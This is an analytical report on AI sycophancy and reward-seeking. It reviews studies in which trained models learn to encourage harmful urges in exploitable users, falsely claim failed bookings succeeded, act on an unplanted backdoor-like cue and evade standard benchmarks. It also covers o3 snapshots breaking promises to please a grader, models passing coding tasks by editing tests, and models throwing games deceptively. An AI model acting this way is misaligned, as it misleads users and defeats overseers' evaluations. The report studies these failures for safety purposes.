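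*The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on opinions about feminism with 616 people in Britain, most of whom talked aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes. Nearly all the conversations were sycophantic. Sycophancy was associated with how much people enjoyed the conversation, but not with whether their opinions changed. This is only weak evidence that sycophancy doesn't change opinions, because there were few non-sycophantic conversations for comparison.

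### Users who try to get less of it

Some people change how they write so that chatbots flatter them less. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025 on Reddit's ChatGPT forum. By their rough keyword count, about 8% of the discussion was about custom instructions or prompts meant to reduce sycophancy.

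Some users asked ChatGPT questions that gave no hint of the answer they hoped for, or wrote in a colder, more technical tone. Others told it to challenge their reasoning or play a critical character. One reported that beginning an instruction with "Be" worked better than "You are". Some also tested ChatGPT, including one who deliberately proposed bad business ideas and reported that it supported them regardless of merit.

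The business trap is deliberate user behaviour, but ChatGPT didn't have to detect the trap to respond well. It should point out what is wrong with a bad idea whether the user is sincere or testing it. Its failure to do so is evidence of sycophancy or poor business sense, but doesn't show whether it suspected a trap.

All of this is what users say worked for them. They rarely had a comparison, and because replies vary as much as Klem and Peters found, a new prompt will often seem to help by luck. Some of the examples also change the question. One user contrasted asking whether bananas are an allergen, because they felt unwell after eating one, with asking about the benefits and drawbacks of bananas. The second version produced a more balanced answer but left out that the user had felt unwell, which a doctor would want to know. Rewording a question to hide the answer the user hopes for can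 also remove information the model needs in order to help.

Jain and colleagues cite a controlled experiment in which models agreed more often when users stated their view in the first message than when they raised it as a later objection. This result and the comparison of "I believe" with "They believe" give some support to the advice to keep one's opinion out of the question. Steering Llama towards "seeking information" made its replies less validating, so telling a model that one wants information could also help, though a prompt may not have the same effect as editing the activations.

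A model that criticises harshly because the user demanded it is still accommodating the user. To find out whether the demand makes the model's judgement more useful, a researcher would have to test it on sound work as well as flawed work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model normally objects to 40% of flawed plans and 10% of sound ones, but objects to 80% of flawed plans and 70% of sound ones after a demand for brutal honesty. The user would then learn very little from an objection, because the model would be only slightly more likely to object to a flawed plan than to a sound one, when before it was four times as likely. The user would still feel that the demand had worked, because the model would catch twice as many flawed plans.

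Some users welcome validation. Noshin and colleagues estimate that about 10% of the discussion was positive about sycophancy or similar behaviour, roughly the same share as expressed serious concerns. Several users credited ChatGPT's warmth with helping them through trauma or isolation. A single level of bluntness would therefore suit some of these people badly, which is a reason to want a model that can tell them apart.

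### Objections that are easy to answer

The tests so far check for too much agreement. In a 2026 blog post, *Advanced AI sycophancy*, Sean Goedecke suggests that newer models may have learned to flatter by disagreeing. He argues that clever people often dislike open praise but enjoy rebutting an objection, so a model could please them by raising one that sounds rigorous but that they can answer by clarifying their idea. Goedecke offers this as a suspicion and does not appear to cite any test of it.

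Goedecke's main example is his own drafts. When an argument ran from A to B to C, a model would sometimes suggest putting B first. If he made the change and showed the result to a new instance of the same model, it sometimes suggested restoring the original order. This looks like criticism for its own sake, but it doesn't show that the model tailored the criticism to him, because the new instance presumably had little to go on except the draft. A model that always suggests some small change when asked for feedback would do the same with anyone.

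If Goedecke is right, some existing tests would miss the problem. In the study by Jain and colleagues, the judge classified a reply as not sycophantic if it contained any hint that the user was at fault, so a model that learned to add one mild reproach would pass. GPT-5.1's agreement did not rise significantly with the student's profile, but the published rates don't show whether the model really became no more sycophantic or got better at token criticism.

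An experiment would need drafts that each contain one fatal flaw and several trivial ones, as agreed by independent experts. The model would receive each draft after one of four histories:

- a conversation with an expert who bristles at both praise and serious criticism
- a conversation with an expert who readily concedes good objections
- a conversation with a beginner
- no earlier conversation

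The request for feedback would be identical. Experts who didn't know the history would record whether the reply identified the fatal flaw and how easily the author could answer its objections.

Goedecke's hypothesis predicts that the touchy expert would get plenty of objections but hear about the fatal flaw less often than the user with no history. The expert who concedes gracefully should hear about it more often than the touchy one. If the model only has a habit of finding something to object to, the mix of serious and trivial objections should be about the same for everyone. If it named the fatal flaw in 60% of replies with no history, about 170 replies per history would usually be enough to detect a fall to 45% with another history. The researchers would want to spread these replies over many drafts and write each history in several styles, so that no particular phrase could explain the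 difference.

Goedecke also wonders whether the same habit explains who gets new mathematics out of AI. On his account, people succeed either by bluntly asking for a breakthrough, which gives the model no personality to flatter, or by already being brilliant, while everyone else gets feedback matched to their abilities. This is close to the 2022 finding about education, and it is easier to test than flattery because mathematical answers can be checked. Researchers could give a model the same hard problems after a conversation with a struggling student, after one with a professional mathematician, after an equally long conversation about something else to control for distraction, and with no conversation at all. If the model does worst after the conversation with the student, its apparent view of the user has made its answers less accurate.

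## Training for approval, and whether models seek reward

A chatbot that adapts its replies to the person asking may have learned to do so because developers train it on people's approval. People approve of different things, so a model that can infer what kind of person is rating it will get more approval than one that responds to everyone the same way.

In this made-up example, a developer trains a chatbot on thumbs-up ratings from people who play tic-tac-toe against it. Of these players, 60% want a proper game and 40% want an easy win. When a player is one square from winning, the chatbot can block that square or leave it open. The table gives the share of games that earn a thumbs-up.

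| Chatbot's play | Users who want a proper game | Users who want an easy win | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always blocks | 80% | 40% | 64% |
| Always leaves the row open | 30% | 90% | 54% |
| Suits its play to the user | 80% | 90% | 84% |

A chatbot that can't tell users apart does best by always blocking, and being able to tell them apart adds another 20 points. A chatbot that guesses correctly three times in four earns a thumbs-up in 71.5% of games. Guessing beats always blocking as long as the guesses are right more than 60% of the time, which is how often the chatbot would be right if it assumed that everyone wanted a proper game.

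The chatbot can get those extra points only if the conversation contains some sign of who will rate it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, point out that a model in RLHF generally has no information about the paid annotator who will judge its reply, so it can only learn what pleases annotators on average. It does get such information when annotators chat with it themselves or when users give the ratings.

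This calculation doesn't require the chatbot to know that someone is rating it. Training makes well-rated replies more likely, so the chatbot could learn to block for one sort of user and not another without representing ratings.

### What early raters preferred

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) examined which features of a reply people prefer. The researchers took 15,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's RLHF data, in which a person had marked one reply of each pair as better. GPT-4 compared the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's views. The researchers then fitted a statistical model to predict the person's choice from these features. It was right about 71.3% of the pairs not used to fit it, roughly as often as a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained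 on the same data.

Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the features that best predicted which reply people chose. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. People also tended to prefer truthful replies. Williams and colleagues cite this dataset as one where annotators talked to the model themselves, so annotators were often judging whether replies matched their own views.

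The same work contains a hint that the scoring model used in training was already sensitive to what a user wanted. Sharma and colleagues generated several replies to each question and kept the one that the scoring model for Claude 2 rated highest. When they added a dialogue in which the user explicitly asked for truthful replies, the top-rated replies were more truthful. Training against such a scorer would tend to reward a network for noticing what the user has asked for.

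These models and data are old, and developers have since changed how they train models. The study shows that approval once favoured agreement, but not how much current training rewards it.

### A model that learned whom to harm

Williams and colleagues ran the most direct experiment on whether training for approval leads a model to treat users differently. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training. In each round, the model talked to thousands of simulated users, and another language model rated each conversation from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. They treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-ups and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-downs, then trained the model on them with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which learns from single good and bad examples and doesn't need pairs. They repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

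Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated roughly 130,000 opening situations of four kinds. At first, all the simulated users gave feedback the researchers call *gameable*, meaning a harmful reply could earn a good rating.

| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for a harmful urge, such as gambling | To encourage the urge |
| Booking help, with a booking tool that always failed | Not having to hear about the error | To claim that the booking had worked, or to talk the user out of it |
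| Advice on a risky action | The user taking the action and enjoying it | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Political questions | Agreement | To agree with even extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. One trained model told a pharmacist with a gambling problem that selling medication taken from the pharmacy was more like a temporary loan.

#### Two users in a hundred

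Most people who talk to a chatbot about an addiction probably don't want encouragement, so the researchers then made only some of the therapy users gameable. Each conversation opened with a profile note, like those a chatbot with memory keeps, that listed the user's name, age, job, history and character traits. The traits suggested that the gameable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and that the others made their own decisions.

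Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful urges while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The effect showed little sign of weakening as their share shrank. This is the pattern in the bottom row of the tic-tac-toe table, where the chatbot earns the most by treating the two groups differently.

Telling users apart is easy when a note describes someone as gullible, so Williams and colleagues tried other cues. In these versions, half of the users were gameable.

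| What distinguished the two groups | Result |
|---|---|
| The user's message, fairly clearly, with no profile note | The model learned the harmful behaviour faster than with the "gullible" note |
| The user's message, but only subtly, with no profile note | It struggled when it had one turn to reply, but had no trouble with two |
| Only how the user responded during the conversation | It behaved harmfully with 75% of gameable users and 20% of the others |
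| Favourite colour in the profile note, red or blue | It learned faster than with the "gullible" note |

The researchers suspect that the word "gullible" slowed learning because it made the model more careful with that user.

The colour result shows that the model didn't need insight into people, because it had learned that a reference to red, such as a lucky red armband, went with users who rewarded encouragement. Williams and colleagues compare this to a *backdoor*, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave, except that nobody planted this one on purpose. By the definition used here, the model had information about the user and acted on it, but it hadn't inferred what the user wanted from relevant evidence.

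The version in which the users began identically is closer to the case of a user who hides their purpose, because the model had to learn from how the person responded. The model also made the most mistakes in this version, and its approach probably would not have worked if only 2% of users had been gameable. At the same error rates, it would have behaved harmfully with about 13 ordinary users for every gameable one, and the ordinary users would have rated it badly. Williams and colleagues point out that an uncertain model's best choice depends on how common each kind of user is. The finding about 2% of users therefore applies when a note states the user's type, and nobody has shown it for a type that the model has to work out.

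#### Harder to catch

Standard tests mostly failed to detect the change. Williams and colleagues' trained models often barely changed their scores on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, and the therapy model trained with 2% gameable users matched the original model. Benchmark questions are worded as an ordinary user would ask them, so they rarely trigger behaviour that a model shows only to a few users.

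Attempts to prevent the harm only partly worked. Mixing in conventional safety data did little to reduce harm in the therapy setting, even when it made up as much as 75% of the training examples, though it improved the benchmark scores. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, this stopped the model from lying about the booking, but the model learned to cast doubt on the trip instead.

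Williams and colleagues also had a trained model write out its reasoning before replying. Although the model had become very good at earning approval from particular people, it almost always justified the harmful reply as good for the user, and only rarely gave an openly harmful motive. This is weak evidence about motives because, as the researchers stress, written reasoning can misrepresent how a model reached its answer.

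The main limit is that every user was simulated. The researchers decided which users would reward harm and had a language model play them, so the experiment can't show how many real people would do the same. Some of the situations were also artificial, such as a booking tool that never worked. Williams and colleagues acknowledge these limits and argue that their result needs only a small minority of real users to reward bad advice. That seems reasonable for the claim that such targeting can emerge. They also found similar harmful behaviour in Google's larger Gemma 2 models, though they didn't test the 2% case on them. But real thumbs-up data is sparse and noisy, and real users press the button for much more varied reasons.

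### The April 2025 ChatGPT update

A version of this problem soon affected real users. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more flattering and more likely to validate people's doubts, anger and impulsive plans. The company began withdrawing the update three days later.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. The company thought that this and other changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before the release, some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but users in a small trial seemed to like it. OpenAI also said that users' saved memories sometimes made the sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that memory increased it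 broadly.

This is good evidence that user ratings can push a widely used model towards flattery, but weak evidence of user modelling, since a model with a fixed habit of agreeing could have received the same ratings. OpenAI did not say whether the updated model flattered some kinds of user more than others. The remark about memory is consistent with Jain and colleagues' later findings on profiles, but we don't know in either case whether the model used its notes to work out what a particular person would reward.

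### Does the model care what the grader thinks?

A model that flatters users may have learned the habit because flattery scored well in training, or it may be working out what will score well now, which is reward-seeking. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because, whenever the grader rewards what the developers want, a model trying to satisfy the grader behaves the same as one trying to do what the developers want.

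To separate them, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, change what a model believes about its grader and check whether its behaviour changes to match. They start with a harmless choice, such as whether to build a list in Python code with a loop or with a more compact form called a list comprehension.

1. A language model writes thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news stories and style guides. About 4,600 of them state that OpenAI's automated grader prefers comprehensions, and as many again state that users prefer loops. None shows an AI acting on this.
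2. The researchers train a copy of the model to predict the text of these documents, as in pretraining, so that it absorbs the claims.
3. They train a second copy on documents that swap the two preferences.
4. Both copies get the same programming tasks. If the first copy writes more comprehensions than the second, the model is following the grader over the users.

Højmark and colleagues call the difference between the copies the *contrastive gap*. They usually compute it in log-odds, because a rate that is already close to 0% or 100% can't move much further:

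Δ = ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − ln(p₂ / (1 − p₂))

Here *p₁* is how often the model shows a given behaviour when it believes the grader favours that behaviour, and *p₂* is how often it does so when it believes the grader favours the opposite.

The documents have to describe a grader whose preference conflicts with someone else's. In early trials, the documents described only one party's preference, and the models assumed that others shared it. One model, which the researchers had trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that EU law favoured comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must endorse EU law, and wrote comprehensions. A model that was only trying to help users could likewise infer what they wanted from what the grader wanted.

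Telling the model about the grader in a prompt would be simpler, but the model's awareness that it is being evaluated can change its behaviour. When the researchers tried it, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict between grader and user as a test and submitted the code that users preferred.

As a check, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the test identified the right target for all three. On the other three sets of tasks, it failed for the user-pleasing version, which appeared to lean slightly towards the grader. The researchers blame weak training of that version, and note that gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader. They may be right, but the test still did worst on the kind of model that matters most for sycophancy.

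#### What the test found

Højmark and colleagues applied the test to four snapshots of OpenAI's o3, taken during reinforcement learning meant to improve its abilities and before any safety training. Across 14 sets of programming tasks, later snapshots more often followed the grader when it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law. Their behaviour changed comparatively little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader.

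The researchers then repeated the experiment with honesty in place of coding style. In one task, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but then can't finish the job without it. One set of documents stated that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other set stated the reverse.

| Snapshot of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap in log-odds |
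|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

In one transcript, the late snapshot wrote that the leadership treated any broken commitment as a failure and that the grader would only run the unit tests. It then wrote "This is explicit deception" and broke its promise. The researchers picked this transcript for its clarity, and most are presumably messier. The same pattern appeared in a second task, in which the model had to falsify reports to avoid bad consequences.

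Training that rewards cheating seems to strengthen the effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two open models on programming tasks where they learned to pass by editing the tests. This raised the average shift towards the grader's preferred style from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

The results for o3 come from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. Højmark and colleagues also warn that a null result on a new model could mean that the model had not absorbed the documents. They did not test ordinary chat, and they suggest that a model may rely on rules of thumb about user satisfaction in conversation but reason explicitly about graders on tasks that resemble its training. In a discussion of *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, one of the researchers agreed that the method could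 be used to study sycophancy but said they had hardly explored such uses.

Newer models show related signs. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that activations in Claude Opus 4.8 suggested awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even though neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one. In Claude Fable 5, steering against its internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward. There is therefore at least some evidence that models represent a grader and that this affects what they do, but no one has shown as much for a representation of a user who is pretending.

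### Reflex or reward pursuit

Daily use of the same models often looks different. In 2026, a blogger who regularly uses GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 argued that the annoying behaviours users encounter are mostly *reflexes*, trained habits that stay the same when evidence in the conversation changes. *Reward pursuit*, by contrast, adapts to that evidence.

His main example is the verbal tics of recent models. He supposes that during training a language model judged many kinds of reply against a fixed list of desirable features. The list's author presumably expected those features to please users, but the judge only checked whether they were present. The model being trained could then score well by repeating the same few phrases, without taking the user into account.

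If a model were pursuing the user's approval, a complaint should change its behaviour. The blogger reports that Fable can agree that a habit annoys him, explain accurately why, and then do it again. Fable seems to model him well without using that model to adapt its behaviour.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, recorded more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol on its programming tasks than by any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. Yet the blogger, who uses Sol almost every day for programming and software design, can't recall it cheating. He suggests that models pursue reward when a task looks like a graded exercise and mostly behave sensibly otherwise. When he gives a model a numerical score to raise, it raises the score in ways that miss the point, but he gets much better results when he presents the same criteria as a description of what he wants. He calls this anecdotal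 and says his explanation still needs testing.

One of the researchers behind the belief test replied that the blogger was relying too heavily on his own experience. He argued that models do adapt to what they believe the grader wants, as the o3 results show, and that they cheat fairly regularly in everyday programming. He pointed to Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, which describes models that try to make a task look successful and keep doing so when people try to prevent it. The blogger accepted that models can pursue reward and that other users may see more misbehaviour than he does. He still reads Redwood's examples as reflexes, because the behaviour persists even when the user plainly dislikes it and isn't fooled.

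This last step is weaker than it looks, because a user's complaint is evidence about the user, and a reward-seeking model might be trying to please someone else. If it expected a grader to check for certain phrases regardless of the user's reaction, it would keep producing them after the complaint, just as it would if they were a reflex. Continuing after a complaint is therefore evidence against the model seeking this user's approval, but it is little evidence about whether the model seeks a grader's. Testing that would require running the belief test on the habit itself, with one copy of the model believing that the grader likes the phrases and another believing that the grader dislikes them.

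Another commenter doubted that good behaviour in daily use needs a separate explanation. Developers may also train coding models on realistic requests with complicated marking schemes that are hard to guess. The easiest way to score well would then be to do what the user wants, so the same pressure to score well could produce cheating in some settings and real help in others.

### Three ways to treat a user who wants to lose

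The tic-tac-toe player who passes up wins on purpose would be a good test of these explanations. A model that reflexively goes easy on weak players would leave the row open even for this user, whereas a model pursuing the user's approval would work out what would please them, and so would block the row and win.

Tracking what the user wants doesn't show that a model is seeking reward, however. A model that was trying to help would also work out that this user wants to lose, and would also win. Users usually approve of what helps them, which is why approval is useful for training. To distinguish seeking approval from trying to help, an experiment has to include a user who would approve of something other than what helps them.

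Suppose a user is preparing for a school tournament and asks the chatbot to play its best, because they need to learn to spot threats. Over several games, they have given a thumbs-up whenever they won and a thumbs-down whenever they lost. Blocking the user's row would help them learn, but leaving it open would be more likely to get a thumbs-up.

| What drives the chatbot | User who wants to lose | User who has asked for an easy win | User who needs practice but punishes every loss |
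|---|---|---|---|
| Reflex of going easy | Leaves the row open | Leaves the row open | Leaves the row open |
| Pursuit of the user's approval | Blocks | Leaves the row open | Leaves the row open |
| Honest helpfulness | Blocks | Leaves the row open | Blocks |

The evidence covers very little of this table. RohanS made clear to o1 what would please him, but o1 may have been unable to play better. Witten's sad and cheerful users did not want different results from the game.

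A model might also block in the third case to earn reward, if it expected an expert reviewer to mark the strength of its moves. The researchers could check for this by combining the game with the belief test. One copy of the model would learn from invented documents that reviewers score game chats by the user's rating, and another that they score them by whether the chatbot did what the user asked. Both sets of documents would have to describe players' wishes in the same way, because a helpful model might reasonably change its play if they differed. If the first copy left the row open for the tournament player and the second blocked it, the chatbot would be choosing its moves to score well with the reviewer.

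## Whether letting a user win is honest

Suppose a chatbot playing tic-tac-toe can detect that the user needs one more square to complete the top row, but it leaves that square open and the user wins. Whatever the reason for the move, whether the chatbot misled the user depends on what the user believes after the game.

Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Spontaneous Rational Deception?*, treat deception as a misrepresentation of the truth that can bring about some behaviour in the recipient, typically to the deceiver's benefit. They leave out intent because researchers haven't settled whether it makes sense to attribute intentions to language models. They borrow this approach from the study of animals. For example, a plover that drags its wing as if it were broken can draw a fox away from its nest, and a biologist can call this deceptive without knowing what the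 plover intends.

On this approach, a chatbot deceives a user when it gives them a false belief because that belief leads to some response, such as a thumbs-up or another game. The model could have planned this, or training could have rewarded replies with this effect, much as evolution favoured plovers whose display fooled foxes.

A chatbot that loses because it can't see a threat doesn't deceive the user, who correctly believes they beat an opponent that was trying. An honest loss and a dishonest one can consist of the same moves, so it matters that Witten's results don't show whether Claude held back or lost track of the board.

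### Four versions of one game

In each version below, the chatbot sees the threat, could block it, and plays elsewhere.

A user who asked for an easy game knows the chatbot is holding back, so winning doesn't mislead them about that, but they could still be wrong about how much. Someone who asks for "a bit easier" probably expects an opponent that makes occasional mistakes. If the chatbot loses every game on purpose, the user may believe they can beat a mediocre player without ever having done so.

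If the chatbot says "I left that row open for you" without being asked, the user has falsely believed for a few seconds that it missed the row. That is a very short deception if the chatbot left the row open to please them. In *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, the blogger thezvi says his own code of honesty allows a similar deception in harmless jokes, provided the truth comes out within a few minutes. A chatbot could avoid even this by announcing beforehand that it will go easy.

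The admission also has to be true. A model that blundered and then claimed it had let the user win would give the user a false belief about its strength. It might do this without intending to mislead, since a model's account of its own reasons can be wrong.

A chatbot that lets a user win without commenting on it has said nothing false, but its move creates a false belief because people ordinarily assume an opponent is trying to win. An adult who knows that a careful player never loses at tic-tac-toe will conclude that the chatbot is bad at it, which is false but doesn't flatter them. A child who doesn't know this may conclude that she is good at it.

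Whether the silent loss is deception depends on why the chatbot left the row open. If training rewarded it for games that left users pleased with themselves, the loss meets the definition of deception. If it learned the habit from stories in which adults let children win, and the user's reaction played no part, it misled the user without deceiving them. If the user asks "Did you let me win?" and the chatbot denies it, the chatbot is lying, whatever the explanation for the move.

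If the chatbot loses on purpose and then praises the win, for example by writing "You set that up brilliantly", it creates a second false belief, about the user's skill. Such praise is also sycophantic. The chatbot could say "Good game" without sycophancy, since few people take that as an assessment, and it could truthfully praise a sound opening move.

### The objection that a model can't flatter

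Germani and Spitale (2026), in *Complacent, Not Sycophantic*, would object to calling any of this sycophancy. They trace the word to Athens, where a *sykophantes*, literally someone who shows figs, was an informer who denounced others, often falsely, under laws about exporting figs. The word later came to mean a deceiver and then a flatterer, but always someone acting for a social or strategic reason. They argue that language models have no such reasons, and propose the word *complacency* for a model's tendency to go along with what users write because its training data, rewards and design favour agreement over correction.

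Germani and Spitale call chatbots complacent rather than sycophantic because they don't think the chatbot itself is a flatterer. A company can be sycophantic if it tunes a chatbot to keep people comfortable and coming back, and a well-meaning company can produce a complacent chatbot by accident. They add that researchers can measure complacency without guessing at motives, for example by counting how often a model accepts a false premise.

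The user is misled whether or not the chatbot had a motive, though. The child who thinks she is good at tic-tac-toe is just as wrong, and she will be just as surprised when she plays her cousin. Germani and Spitale would probably agree, since they write that a complacent model repeats people's false beliefs in fluent, confident prose that makes those beliefs seem better justified. Neither the definition of deception used here nor this report's definition of sycophancy mentions a motive, so their objection is to the word and doesn't change the harm.

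They also worry that calling models sycophantic will lead people to teach the model not to flatter when they should be examining the rewards that produced the flattery. But developers teach a model largely through those rewards, so these seem to be the same task.

A more serious problem is that "complacency" means passivity. The word suits a chatbot that agrees with a conspiracy theory, but not one that identifies a move that would block the user's win and plays elsewhere. It also doesn't fit the model that Williams and colleagues trained, which encouraged harmful urges only in the few users who would reward it.

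Taylor and Bergen's own experiment gives some evidence that a model can be more likely to make a false statement when it would be useful. They had eight models play simple games in which the model picked one of two options and sent the other player a message before that player picked. Nobody told the models to lie. In a game where one player's gain is the other's loss, Llama 3 70B misreported its choice in 71 of 144 rounds and Claude Opus in 32. When the other player had already picked, so that the message could change nothing, the counts fell to 25 and 5.

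Llama's results don't fully fit the pattern. It also misreported its choice 61 times in a game where both players do best by coordinating, so some of its false messages probably came from confusion. The models are also old, from 2024 or earlier. Still, merely failing to object would not explain why a model sent fewer false messages once they had become useless.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

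OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave, which OpenAI acknowledges they don't yet fully do. The October 2025 version covers two of the four games fairly clearly. A user who asks for an easy game has given an explicit instruction, which can override the default rule against misleading people. The false praise breaks two rules. OpenAI bans white lies told to make someone feel better, and it wants its models to give feedback like "a firm sounding board" rather than dole out praise. In one example, a user who has practised drawing for a while says they are still bad at faces, and OpenAI marks the reply "I bet you're better than you think" as a violation.

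It is less clear whether losing on purpose without saying so is dishonest. OpenAI counts "deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding of the truth" as a lie of omission. Whether the chatbot tried to win is part of the truth about the game. It is plainly material to someone preparing for a tournament, but not obviously so in a casual two-minute game. OpenAI also says that only explicit instructions can lift the rule, so a user's childish spelling or sad message wouldn't entitle a model to lose secretly.

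Another example, however, gives some support to letting a user win. When a user asks whether the tooth fairy is real, OpenAI prefers a reply that neither confirms nor denies it, because the user might be a parent with a child listening. A model may therefore leave a child's false belief alone. But the child's family created that belief, whereas a chatbot that loses on purpose creates the user's false belief about the game.

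A developer's instructions could settle the matter. If a company built a game for small children and told the model to lose sometimes without telling them, the model should generally comply, though OpenAI warns that using its models to mislead people may break its usage policies.

These honesty rules don't mention games or holding back effort by name, but OpenAI does disapprove of reduced effort in ordinary work. A model asked to rename every variable in a long file breaks the rules if it converts part of the file and abbreviates the rest, even if it admits this. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record updates to the document in December 2025 and August 2026. The second added a section titled "Be clear about capabilities and limits", but the notes mention no rule about games.

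Anthropic's equivalent is *Claude's Constitution*, which it uses in training Claude. In it, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) ask Claude not to tell even the white lies that most people consider harmless, or to hand over a watered-down result while pretending otherwise. They exempt *performative assertions*, such as lines in a role-play, which both sides understand are not the speaker's own view. As an example of people agreeing that words may be false, thezvi gives the board game Diplomacy, in which players lie to each other while negotiating.

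A user who asks for an easy game has made an agreement of that kind, but a user whose chatbot opponent loses on purpose without telling them hasn't. Still, a move in tic-tac-toe isn't an assertion, so a rule about assertions doesn't apply to it. The rule about watered-down results might apply, depending on what the task is. A thrown game is a watered-down result if the user wants an opponent, but it may be the best the chatbot can do if the user wants a pleasant ten minutes. "Let's play tic-tac-toe" could mean either, and these rules don't specify which to assume.

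### Handicaps in games between people and machines

Game designers faced this problem long before chatbots. Rollason's *Playing Badly Well* (2019) describes how his company weakened its chess program. The program played at about master strength, far above nearly everyone who used it. The usual methods worked badly. A program that searches only one move ahead still checks every capture, so it remains too strong for beginners. Adding random numbers to its evaluations makes it weaker, but it then plays moves that no weak human would, such as sending a knight back to its starting square for no reason.

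Rollason's program estimates how likely a person would be to overlook each threat. A threat is easier to miss if the attacking piece is far away or the capture lies several moves ahead, and harder if the target is the queen. When the estimate passes a threshold, the program ignores the threat. In one well-known trap, the version with these errors missed a double sacrifice that the ordinary version found immediately, although both searched to the same depth. Depending on the setting, the weakened program won between 15% and 40% of its games at the same search depth. Players could set traps for it that a human opponent might have fallen for.

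This program disguises its deliberate mistakes as natural ones, but its players choose a level, so they know it isn't playing at full strength. The disguise only makes the easy game better. Some racing games slow the computer's cars when the player falls behind, without telling the player, which is much closer to a chatbot losing on purpose without saying so.

A parent who lets a four-year-old win usually doesn't tell the child, and few people would call the parent a liar. The argument for letting the child win is that a child who loses every game stops playing and so learns nothing. Games at the right level are also more fun, for adults as well as children. A complete beginner would probably lose nearly every game to one of the strongest models, which would be dull.

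The argument against letting a user win is that people judge how good they are by whether they win. The tournament player from the previous section would arrive unable to spot threats but pleased with their progress. A child who discovers that she was told "well played" after games she was allowed to win also has reason to doubt that praise after games she won herself. People tend to rate flattering replies highly and often fail to notice the flattery, so a chatbot can't rely on complaints to detect when it has gone too far.

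A parent is also in a better position than a chatbot to do this well. Parents know how old the child is and can let her win less often as she improves, and she will soon find out how well she really plays from games with other children. A chatbot may not know whether it is playing a child or an adult, and someone who plays only against chatbots may never meet an opponent who shows them their real level.

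An open handicap avoids most of the honesty problem. Chess teachers sometimes start without their queen, and a chatbot could offer to let the user take back moves. In OpenAI's example of a mathematics tutor, the model withholds the solution and asks the student for ideas, which deceives nobody. The user loses only the pleasure of falsely believing that they beat an opponent at full strength. Rollason's app hosted over a million games a day at its peak, which suggests that many people enjoy beating an opponent they know is weakened, though he concedes that he has no formal proof that its human-like errors explain its popularity.

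### When the user is the one losing on purpose

When a user keeps passing up wins, the user is the one holding back without saying so. The chatbot could play along, play to win, or ask the user about it.

Playing along means treating the user as the beginner they appear to be and going easy on them, which assumes they want to win. If they are trying to lose, both players will avoid the winning square, and neither will get what they want.

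Playing to win suits users who want a proper game and users who want to lose, and it doesn't mislead them about the chatbot's effort. OpenAI's default assumption that users' long-term goals include learning and truth-seeking also supports playing to win. It serves only users who want an easy win badly.

So the chatbot often doesn't need to know whether the missed wins were deliberate. A question is worth asking only if the answer could change what the chatbot does next, and in most games the useful question is whether the user would like an easier game.

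The invented approval figures in the previous section can show when that question is worth the interruption. There, blocking the wrong user or leaving the row open for the wrong user cost 50 points of approval. If *p* is the probability that the user wants an easy win, and the chatbot would otherwise make its best guess, then knowing the answer is worth

50 × (the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p*)

points on average. With *p* at 40%, that is 20 points. With *p* at 5%, it is 2.5. If the question annoys people enough to cost 5 points, the chatbot should ask only when *p* is between 10% and 90%. The same calculation works with any better measure of what people want than approval.

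OpenAI similarly advises its models to weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the user's time. It suggests that stating an assumption the user can correct may work better than asking a trivial question. For example, a chatbot could write "I'll play properly unless you'd like an easier game" before the first move.

Asking "Did you miss that on purpose?" has more drawbacks. A real beginner learns that their move was bad enough to look deliberate and is shown the winning square, which they might have preferred to find themselves. If the user was testing the chatbot, the question ends the test. The answer may also be false, because someone pretending to be a beginner has a reason to say it was an accident.

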